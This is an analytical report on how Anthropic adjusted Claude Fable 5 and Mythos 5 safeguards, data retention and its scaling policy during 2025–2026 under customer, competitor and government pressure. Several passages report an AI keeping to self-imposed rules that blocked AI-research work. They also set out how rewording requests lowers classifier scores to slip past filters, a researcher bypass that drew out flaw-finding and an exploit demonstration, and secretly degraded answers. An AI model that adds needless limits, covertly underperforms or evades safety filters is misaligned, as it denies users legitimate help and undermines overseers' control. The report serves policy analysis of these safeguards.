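Customers can put pressure on a developer to relax a safeguard. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep all customers' prompts to its Mythos and Fable models, and the models' answers, for 30 days to help it detect new kinds of cyberattack. Many business customers were used to "zero retention", under which the developer keeps nothing. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic predicted the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

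Customers complained on social media, and OpenAI continued to offer zero retention to eligible users of its most advanced models. OpenAI was also testing a system that would hide customers' conversations from the company even while its models processed them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists Fable's data retention among several problems behind Anthropic's difficult summer, along with unpopular models and an impressive competitor, OpenAI's Astra.

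On November 23 Anthropic launched an alternative that it had developed with more than 100 customers, including investment banks and law firms. Customers must still keep the data for 30 days, but they can store it with their own cloud provider and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software occasionally scans the stored data for signs of sophisticated attacks. If it finds any, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic. The customer receives the details and decides what to do, while Anthropic can't read the conversations. Bonifacic (2026) described the change as a softening of the rule in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

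It is hard to say whether this was a refinement or a rollback, and nobody has published figures on how many attacks either version detected. The data and the automatic scans remain, and if the scans catch as many attacks as before, Anthropic has removed most of the burden and kept the protection. But its staff can no longer read a suspicious conversation to check whether an alert is a false alarm. The new system should work well when a hacker has broken into an honest customer's account, since that customer will want to respond, but less well when the customer is the attacker.

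The case supports the claim that competition puts pressure on costly precautions. Anthropic described the danger to its business in advance, its main rival, OpenAI, did not follow, and Anthropic changed the rule within six months. The case does not show how much of the pressure came from OpenAI. A bank that handles confidential files might have objected to the rule even if every developer had adopted it, though it would then have had no developer without the rule to switch to. Instead of dropping the precaution, Anthropic spent months on engineering to make it less burdensome and kept the underlying requirement.

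### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public has to describe the risks to its business. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 before its first public share sale, therefore shows how the company presents the commercial side of safety to investors.

Parts of Anthropic's IPO filing describe the company's attitude to safety as a handicap. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that it warns of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The clearest example is the company's dispute with the Pentagon, which began when Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said in February that he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.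 Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports the filing's warning that the dispute could also lead other customers to delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra contractual protections. Anthropic's restrictions limited what a customer could do with a model rather than guarding against an unproved ability, but they show that a developer can lose a very large customer over a restriction.

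Other parts of Anthropic's S-1 warn that failure to manage safety risks could damage the company's brand and finances, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Anthropic also tells investors that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, which would leave risks that its own precautions can't remove.

An accident at another company could hurt Anthropic too. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. If attackers move to a rival and succeed there, a selfish developer still suffers part of the damage, so it has an interest in its rivals' protections as well as its own. This gives it a commercial reason to support rules that bind all developers.

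Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with a stated public purpose. They may therefore count harm to strangers as part of H, even if the company would never pay for it, but the law does not specify how much weight to give that harm. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that the company postponed training a powerful new model over security concerns while demand for Claude was growing.

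Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort. Outside evaluators are a relatively small burden, and what they learn about Anthropic's models is useful even if no other company invites them in. A slowdown is a large burden and prevents much less harm if other companies carry on.

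Risk factors are weak evidence about how customers behave. Lawyers include remote possibilities so that investors can't later complain that nobody warned them, so a warning that customers might leave doesn't show that any have. Anthropic's filing has more than 90 pages of risk factors. Mowshowitz also thinks the company was trying to sound as normal as possible and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

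### Does safety attract customers?

If customers prefer careful developers, a protection may gain sales as well as lose them. Williams and colleagues call this a "trust premium". A reputation for safety can attract customers, business partners and talented staff, and it may limit the damage to the company after an accident. A developer that adopts a protection early may also be ready for a later law and have more influence over what it requires.

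Anthropic's growth is at least consistent with this. The Indian Express reports that its revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The number of customers who each brought in at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900. ASL-3 was in force on the company's most capable models throughout the first half of 2026, so the protections did not stop customers from buying. But customers may have come because Claude was good at writing software, and they might have bought even more without the classifiers. Most of this growth also came before June 2026, when Anthropic introduced Fable 5 and the data retention rule.

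Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that competition has favoured safety in another way, because the pressure to release new models has given developers strong incentives to build better alignment tools. Alignment means getting a model to do what people intend. His argument is plausible, because a business that gives an AI agent access to its files wants the agent to follow instructions and not delete the files.

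Customers have less reason to pay for a protection that benefits someone else. A bank gains directly from a reliable agent, and from tight security if the same controls protect its data. It gains almost nothing from a biology classifier, which protects the public from weapons that the bank's staff would not try to build. The bank may still value the developer's general reputation for care, but a rival could build a similar reputation on reliability and privacy alone. The trust premium is therefore likely to be smallest for the precautions that are hardest to justify with evidence.

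In the invented example, the developer would drop its protection after the rival's launch because the protection cost $150 million and was worth only $80 million. A trust premium of $70 million a year would make up the difference. A developer could test whether its real premium is that large by asking customers why they joined or left, or by comparing sales in markets where its safeguards differ.

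## Claude Fable 5: strict safeguards and their adjustment in 2026

Between June and November 2026, Anthropic both loosened and tightened the safeguards on one family of models and gave public reasons for most of the changes. On June 9 it released the first model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was open to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to members of Project Glasswing, the organisations that had been using Mythos Preview to secure their software. In April Anthropic had considered models this capable too dangerous for general release.

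### A broad filter and an early launch

To release the model publicly, Anthropic stopped limiting who could use it and instead limited what users could ask. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, in which someone trains a competing model on Claude's answers. When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. In its launch post, Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average.

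The filter was especially broad in biology. Anthropic's older classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and the company was no longer certain this was enough. It worried about well-resourced groups doing dangerous research, and its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, they predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and they outperformed specialised protein models even though Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, so Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, whether or not they looked harmful.

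The company wanted to release Fable as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". It later estimated that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. Programmers with no interest in biology got a better model sooner, but biologists gained much less because Opus 4.8 still answered most biology questions.

The early launch also suited Anthropic commercially. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, notes that the launch came just over a week after the company confidentially filed to go public. The research firm Forrester, in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), thought a company so close to a share sale would never have held back its best model indefinitely. The strict safeguards let Anthropic start selling the model earlier, although such safeguards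 are usually a competitive handicap.

Anthropic planned to loosen the filters from the start. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Dianne Penn, one of Anthropic's heads of product, described the company as "deliberately more conservative" at launch, and Anthropic expected harmless requests to trigger fewer fallbacks over time. The later loosening is so only weak evidence that the company gave in to pressure. But the launch post set no target for how much protection the narrower filters had to keep, so outsiders had no standard for judging them.

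### Why Anthropic blocked harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company designed its cybersecurity filter to block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as one to find security flaws. The filter also blocked some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

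Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 for danger, and real harm starts at 70. An attacker finds a way to reword requests that lowers their scores by 15 points. If the classifier blocks everything from 70 up, a request that would otherwise score 80 now scores 65 and gets through. If it adds a 20-point margin and blocks everything from 50 up, the rewording works only on requests that would otherwise score below 65, which are harmless. However, the classifier then also blocks every harmless request that scores between 50 and 70.

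Suppose the developer raises the limit from 50 to 65 because customers are complaining. With the same rewording, harmful requests that should score between 70 and 80 get through, so the change is a rollback. If engineers first improve the classifier so that rewording lowers scores by only 5 points, the same change lets no harmful requests through and would be a refinement. Customers would notice the same drop in false positives either way.

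### The hidden limits on AI research

Fable 5 also launched with a restriction on helping with frontier AI development, such as designing the systems that train large models. Anthropic planned to make its answers to these requests less useful without telling users. It could do this by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal numbers or using a slightly retrained version. Anthropic was concerned about helping other developers build powerful models without comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

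Anthropic disclosed the hidden limits in the model's 319-page system card, and researchers reacted furiously within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that it strengthened the argument that companies use safety hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted Anthropic's right to use visible filters for biology and hacking, but argued that the hidden limits had more to do with protecting the company's market position.

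On June 10, a day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in biology and cybersecurity. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's explanation for hiding the limits. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can reword a request until the notice disappears, and that it could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. It warned that users might see more false positives after the change.

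The outcry therefore led Anthropic to change the form of the restriction but not remove it, although Willison would have preferred the company to drop it entirely. The change tightened the restriction for honest users, because more of their requests would trigger the filter, but they would at least know when this happened. The effect on rival developers is less clear, because they can switch to another model at once if they see a notice but might waste weeks if they unknowingly get weaker answers. To find out which version protected better, Anthropic would have to compare how far skilled engineers got with each. The company reversed its decision too quickly for lost sales to have been the cause, so public criticism is the more likely explanation.

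Karnofsky offered little evidence for his prediction that burdensome safeguards would cause a backlash against safety work in general. Ball's reaction provides some. But the limits affected only a tiny share of traffic, and the critics were angrier about the secrecy and who stood to benefit than about the number of blocked requests. A company that judged its safeguards only by "business pain" would probably have considered these limits a small burden.

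The distrust lasted into late November, when a startup founder, Pietro Schirano, accused Claude of sabotaging AI research at every stage. According to Infobae's *“Claude no sabotea el trabajo”, asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026), Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied that the company had trained Claude to do this. He attributed the behaviour to Claude's tendency, in long tasks, to keep following rules it had set for itself and no longer needed. Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude* reports that another founder, Drew Breunig, did not count Claude's apologies as evidence of sabotage, since chatbots apologise even when they were right. But he also thought Anthropic had lost the trust of people working at the frontier of AI.

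By then Anthropic had tightened its safeguards with a new restriction of this kind. While training Fable 5.2, which it released in November, it limited the model's gains in certain research skills, such as improving the design of language models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that these skills were roughly level with those of Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper class of model. Users can't get around the restriction by rewording a request, because the model itself is less skilled, but it also denies that help to honest researchers. Mowshowitz thought it plausible that Anthropic had weakened these skills to stay below its own threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, though he offered no direct evidence of that motive. The day after the launch, Anthropic acknowledged that it had met the threshold anyway,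 based on the progress it expected from future models.

### Export controls and a stricter filter

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both versions of the model because it had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred access for every foreign national, including people living in the United States and, as Fortune (2026) reported, some of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

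Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given access to abilities within the safety margin, but not to the dangerous ones behind it. The bypass had led Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, show how an attacker could exploit one. When Anthropic tested other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

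The company still trained a stricter classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described the two weeks of work with Anthropic as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

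The government caused this tightening, which gave programmers more false alarms. If Anthropic's tests were right, the stricter filter prevented little harm, because an attacker could get the same help from older models. An independent laboratory could check this by measuring how much further attackers got with the bypass than with the best unrestricted alternative.

People who argue against costly precautions mostly expect pressure to weaken protections, but here a government that feared a danger pushed Anthropic to strengthen one, without publishing proof of serious harm. An annoyed customer might cancel one contract, while the government's order stopped all sales of Anthropic's best public model for more than two weeks. After June, the company had a commercial reason to keep a wide safety margin, even if its customers disliked it.

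Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and to report serious jailbreaks quickly. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. The draft considers how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon finding would score low on added ability. If a scale had already been agreed, officials might have demanded a correction without shutting the model down.

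### The August biology update

On August 7 Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 could now help more people understand a laboratory result, study biology or treat patients. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still triggered a fallback, so the model remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

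The engineers rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it would still "generally trigger" for harmful requests and for research that could serve either medicine or weapons. On this evidence, the change was a refinement, since a better classifier should be able to distinguish a question about a cholesterol test from weapons research.

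Still, the update may have reduced protection. Anthropic notes that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. A filter that blocks almost all of biology stops nearly all of these requests because they are still about biology, but a narrower filter has to recognise the attacker's purpose. Anthropic did not publish the share of disguised attacks that the filter caught before and after the update, which would show whether protection fell.

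It is also unclear how much working biologists gained. In August Anthropic applied the 85% figure to biology-related fallbacks in general, but in September it said the same improvement covered harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the later description is more accurate, the figure is weak evidence about the requests that scientists make.

Anthropic changed the fallback model as well as the filter, sending blocked biology requests to Claude Opus 5, released in July, instead of Opus 4.8. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 answers biology and chemistry questions without a fallback because Anthropic considers it less dangerous than Fable 5 in those areas. A fallback prevents harm only if the weaker model can't give the dangerous help, so improving the weaker model can reduce protection even if the filter stays the same. Testing Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and an unrestricted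 Fable 5 on the same dangerous requests would show how much they still differ in the help they can give.

In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that its assessments showed Fable 5 "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor, such as someone developing a biological weapon. This was a stronger claim than it had made about Claude Opus 4 in 2025, when it could not rule the danger out. By August, therefore, the need for the biology safeguards was no longer wholly unproved. The evidence came from capability assessments rather than a trial showing that people got closer to a weapon with Fable 5 than without it, and Anthropic still placed the model below its CB-2 threshold. But the company had not found the model harmless when it loosened the filter, so this was not evidence-based removal.

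Anthropic had promised since the launch to reduce false positives, and user complaints gave it a reason to do so sooner. Competition may have added to the pressure, but nothing Anthropic published about the August update points to a particular rival.

### Access for life scientists

Professional biologists needed a different solution, because much of their work resembles what Anthropic wanted to block. For example, scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. In June Anthropic expected to admit some biomedical researchers to a trusted access programme within weeks. Later that summer, after the release of Opus 5, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* still described the programme as one the company hoped to launch. On September 1 the company announced that it had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification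 Program, which it developed with the US government. By November researchers could apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through the programme.

The delay mattered because the blocked model was useful. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that attach to 12 targets, an early step in developing many drugs. Nearly half of its designs worked in laboratory tests, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. Scientists outside the programme couldn't use Fable for such work but could still use the Opus models.

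The programme is a refinement if its vetting keeps attackers out, since the general filter still applies to everyone else. Anthropic could check the vetting by looking for dangerous requests from approved accounts and by paying testers to apply under false identities. Scientists' demand for access clearly helped bring about the programme. The government's role is harder to judge because its involvement could have slowed enrolment or made Anthropic more willing to open the programme.

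### Narrower hacking filters in September and November

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 with a looser cybersecurity filter. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Some of the reduction came from greater precision. The rest came from letting everyone use the model to find software flaws, which Anthropic had treated as ambiguous and blocked in June. Requests to write exploits or carry out penetration tests (practice break-ins) still went to an Opus model.

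Anthropic allowed flaw-finding for everyone less than three months after a bypass that exposed this capability had helped trigger a national shutdown. There was a good case for the decision, because defenders need to find flaws before they can fix them, and Anthropic's tests in June had shown that weaker models could find the ones in Amazon's report. But attackers need to find flaws too, and Mythos-class models are better at this work than most alternatives. Someone could find a flaw with Fable 5.1 and write the exploit with a less guarded model, the kind of combination Williams and colleagues warned about.

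This part of the update is closer to a rollback than the August biology change was, because Anthropic shortened the list of what it forbade rather than only improving how it recognised the same forbidden requests. Whether protection against real attacks fell depends on how often attackers use Fable for the first step and succeed with another tool for the second. Investigators could learn this from records of actual break-ins, and testers could try the same combination on practice networks.

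Blocks fell again with Fable 5.2, released in November. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer than with Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. The company says the safeguards are as robust as before. The table combines Anthropic's figures to roughly estimate the change since the summer.

| Date | Biology fallbacks (June launch = 100) | Cybersecurity blocks (July = 100) |
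|---|---|---|
| June 9: Fable 5 launches | 100 | Below 100 |
| July 1: Fable 5 returns with a stricter filter | 100 | 100 |
| August 7: biology update | 15 | 100 |
| September 1: Fable 5.1 | 15 | 40 |
| November: Fable 5.2 | 9 | 16 |

These numbers are approximate because Anthropic measured the reductions on different products. Unlike the biology column, the cybersecurity column starts from the stricter July filter, so some of the September drop may only have undone the extra false alarms that followed the export controls.

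Anthropic says customers influenced the September changes. It presented Fable 5.1 as a response to their feedback on price, data retention and safeguards, and cut the price of typical work by about 25%. In *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Axios suggested that this approach could become the new way to release a model, with better performance alone no longer enough. Feedback matters more when customers can go elsewhere, and they could switch to OpenAI or to Anthropic's own Opus 5, which triggered cybersecurity fallbacks less often than Fable 5 and had none in biology.

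Anthropic tightened its protections against distillation while it relaxed filters that annoyed customers. Fable 5.1 made it harder to copy Claude's reasoning for distillation, and Fable 5.2 extended that protection to all accounts that use Anthropic's programming interface. The company had earlier reported that the techniques in Fable 5.2 cut the amount of data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. Because these protections also hinder competitors, the pattern fits Interconnects' suspicion about market position. It also fits Anthropic's explanation that a copied model could spread dangerous abilities without safeguards, so it doesn't establish which motive mattered more.

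### Testing whether protection fell

Researchers could test whether protection fell along with the number of blocks by running the same attacks against the old and new classifiers and counting how many harmful tasks succeed. Both tests would need to use the same underlying model, because a more capable one may complete more harmful tasks even if the classifier is no worse.

Anthropic reported that before the June launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic commissioned tests from two outside organisations and automated attacks from a third, and reported no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak. Anthropic had by then changed how it rates and describes jailbreaks, so the June and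 September results are hard to compare.

Even running the same test on the old and new filters could miss a large change if testers count only rare failures. If testers find a universal jailbreak once every 1,000 hours on average, they have a 37% chance of finding none in a 1,000-hour test. If a looser filter doubled that rate, they would still have a 14% chance of finding none. Counting smaller, more common failures would make a change easier to detect. If 100 of 10,000 automated attacks beat the old filter and 150 beat the new one, a difference that large would rarely arise by chance.

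The hacking abilities that the filter restricts have also grown. In a test with 1,829 known software flaws, Mythos 5.1 found 78.3% and Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Even if the filter misses the same share of attacks, the attackers who get past it can now use a more capable model. Anthropic also limits the danger by still sending blocked hacking requests to Opus 4.8 instead of the stronger Opus models it has since released.

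### The data retention rule

Forrester pointed out that the 30-day data retention rule introduced with Fable 5 overrode existing agreements to retain no data and that customers could not opt out. Two days after the launch, TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) reported that Microsoft had limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft Reportedly Restricts Claude Fable 5 Use Over Anthropic Data Retention Policy*, Anthropic could keep material flagged by its safety systems for up to two years.

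Some of the customers' objections were about confidentiality rules and contracts, and had little to do with competition. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that many customers work under rules about who may see legal advice, unpublished financial information or reports on drug safety. To share such data with a new supplier, they may also have to change contracts and notify their own clients. But these customers could also turn to OpenAI, which introduced a policy in August similar to the one Anthropic was developing, according to The Stack.

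On September 1 Anthropic announced its system that would let customers store the data themselves. On November 10 Help Net Security reported that the system was still in private beta. In the meantime, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention, so for them the original rule lasted less than three months.

The temporary exemption was a rollback, though storing the data with the customer may turn out to be a refinement. The exemption allowed exchanges to be checked one at a time and then discarded, but Anthropic's reason for keeping data was that this would miss the most sophisticated attacks, which can spread across many sessions and accounts. The danger had not receded. In the same announcement, the company described substantial evidence of attempted misuse over the previous months, including cases in which attackers used credentials stolen from business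 customers.

The exemption was temporary, and the eligible companies were unlikely to be attackers. The main danger was that someone else would break into one of their accounts. To find out whether exempt accounts were attacked this way more often, Anthropic would need to compare them with accounts whose data it kept. But it no longer had the stored conversations that would help it find attacks through the exempt accounts.

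## Which written safety promises were dropped and which protections stayed

Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic withdrew or narrowed several promises about future protections but kept most of the protections it had already built. Customers noticed when Anthropic changed Fable's filters because those were already running. A change to a safety framework is easier to miss, since a company can withdraw a promise years before anyone would have felt its effects.

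### Two changes before Claude Opus 4

On May 14, 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed that standard's security requirements. ASL-3 had previously made an exception only for highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. Version 2.2 of the policy made exceptions for all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders, so Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee with access to the weights from stealing them.

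Anthropic said in the policy's changelog that the weapons threat behind ASL-3 involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. It added that few employees were capable of stealing the weights. But an insider who stole the weights and posted them online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model.

Anthropic may also have had a practical reason for the May revision. Karnofsky considered it unrealistic to stop skilled insiders, though he does not link this to the revision. Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" on its public page about the policy. The timing suggests that the approaching launch played a part, but nothing Anthropic has published confirms it.

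The other change concerned Anthropic's 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. A company that writes down the next warning signs early can't later choose them to suit a model it wants to sell. On the day Opus 4 launched, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had released an ASL-3 model without keeping this promise.

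Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to its October 2024 revision, which turned the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) into groups of safeguards. It later said the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely answered that the original promise also covered detailed tests to detect when a model was approaching those thresholds, and that Anthropic had not published any.

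Anthropic dropped the promise on March 31, 2025, about seven weeks before the launch. It disclosed the change in its changelog, saying that keeping the promise would add unnecessary complexity because capability thresholds do not fall naturally into levels. It promised instead to review all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. Its summary for the public page, however, mentioned only the new promise.

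Lovely also asked what a commitment means if a company can change it without public scrutiny. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that the company has a defined process. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. This prevents a single manager from rewriting the policy before a launch, but nobody outside Anthropic's governance can block a change.

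### What version 3.0 removed and kept

Anthropic made much larger changes in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the company's framework as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that language from version 3.0. The table shows the main differences.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
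|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic implies that it will pause if it can't keep risks acceptable | No such promise |
| ASL-3 protections | Mandatory above certain thresholds | Mandatory above certain thresholds, whatever rivals do |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Mandatory above higher thresholds | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Two thresholds, the lower of which calls for a written argument that the risks are acceptable | One threshold, close to the old upper one |
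| Public goals and reports | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months and a Roadmap of safety goals |

The competitor clause qualified all the old requirements, so they were weaker than they look in the table. Even so, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong future protections and could lower them if rivals did without them. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any better protection that a competitor has adopted, provided the cost is similar.

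The rewrite kept the ASL-3 protections intact. Anthropic promised classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, along with access controls, paid searches for jailbreaks and security measures. For models that could help develop novel chemical or biological weapons, it promised protections at least as strong over a wider range of requests. Fable 5's broad biology filter later followed this approach, although Anthropic had not placed the model above the novel-weapons threshold.

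Anthropic removed the lower threshold for AI research when it was becoming hard to show that its models were below it. A model would have crossed the threshold by fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Anthropic continued much of the work after dropping the obligation, although the timing makes it look as if the company removed a threshold it was about to cross. It had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which the policy did not require for a model below the threshold, and it included similar analysis in the new Risk Reports.

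Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the framework without giving a reason. Williams and Freund suggest the company may have concluded that these risks are unlikely to lead to catastrophe.

### The reasons for the rewrite

In its announcement, Anthropic blamed a combination of three problems: the zone of ambiguity weakened the public case that its models were dangerous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the requirements for the higher levels alone. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

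Only the third reason is directly about the burden of the safeguards. The other two explain why Anthropic expected little benefit from bearing that burden alone, because it could neither prove the danger nor count on a government to make rivals do the same.

Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he saw the revision mainly as a way to correct design flaws, and that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave more weight to competition, saying in remarks quoted by Mowshowitz that commitments by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". If Kaplan is right, Anthropic should be willing to restore the stronger promises once its rivals adopt similar ones, but if the design was the main problem, it would have reason to leave them out even then.

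Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an open change to a promise the company would not keep. They also welcomed the Risk Reports, which cover some models Anthropic uses only internally and explain its decisions to go ahead. No other frontier developer did this in a structured way.

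Their main complaint about the new system is that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports. Independent review is required only in narrow circumstances. They think the company could have made more promises that did not depend on what rivals do, such as requiring board approval to release any model above a certain capability. A board vote costs very little, so expense can't explain why Anthropic did not promise one.

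### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Mowshowitz thinks it did, though he thanks Anthropic for saying so before the old rules forced a decision. He points out that the company is now allowed to cross a threshold first, whereas the old competitor clause only let it respond to a less careful rival. He therefore regards what remains as "statements of intent" rather than commitments.

Much of the anger was about how staff had described the policy. When a critic complained that the first version was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and called such criticism lazy. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said he had meant only that its conditions were clear, not that they would never change.

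Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, asked whether staff had used the stricter reading to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation. Drake Thomas of Anthropic conceded that the early policy and many employees had presented "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than version 3.0 reflects, that this showed poor judgement, and that he was among those who had acted badly. He accepted that the policy had played some role in recruitment but doubted that it had hurt the chances of regulation, because a voluntary trial had exposed the flaws in rigid thresholds before anyone wrote them into law.

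Thomas also revealed that, from January 2025, Anthropic's staff could follow early discussions of something like version 3.0. So for about a year, outsiders relied on a policy whose main promise the company was already reconsidering. Karnofsky agrees that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, although it always had the right to revise the policy.

Thomas had reason to defend his employer, so his admission is good evidence that people had grounds to believe the promise. Their belief may also have done some good. If Karnofsky is right that the old policy made Anthropic's models more resistant to jailbreaks, the company kept a protection that the withdrawn promise had helped create.

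### Later revisions and a crossed threshold

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it stated more clearly that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate, and later that month it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it reduced the number of employees who had to receive complete Risk Reports, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people. It said that some of the material was highly sensitive and that its workforce was growing. Other staff still get a version with minimal redactions.

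The May revision again came shortly before an important launch, two weeks before Anthropic released Mythos 5. It changed the definition of the threshold for novel weapons, now called CB-2, and Anthropic said the new definition fitted the threat better. The new wording may have affected Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5 fell below the threshold, but the company still widened the model's biology restrictions.

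Anthropic also rewrote the remaining threshold for AI research, in April and again in July. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost. The company also crosses it if it sees or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, with automated research plausibly responsible for much of the increase. In July Anthropic added that this second condition is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other obstacles keep overall progress steady.

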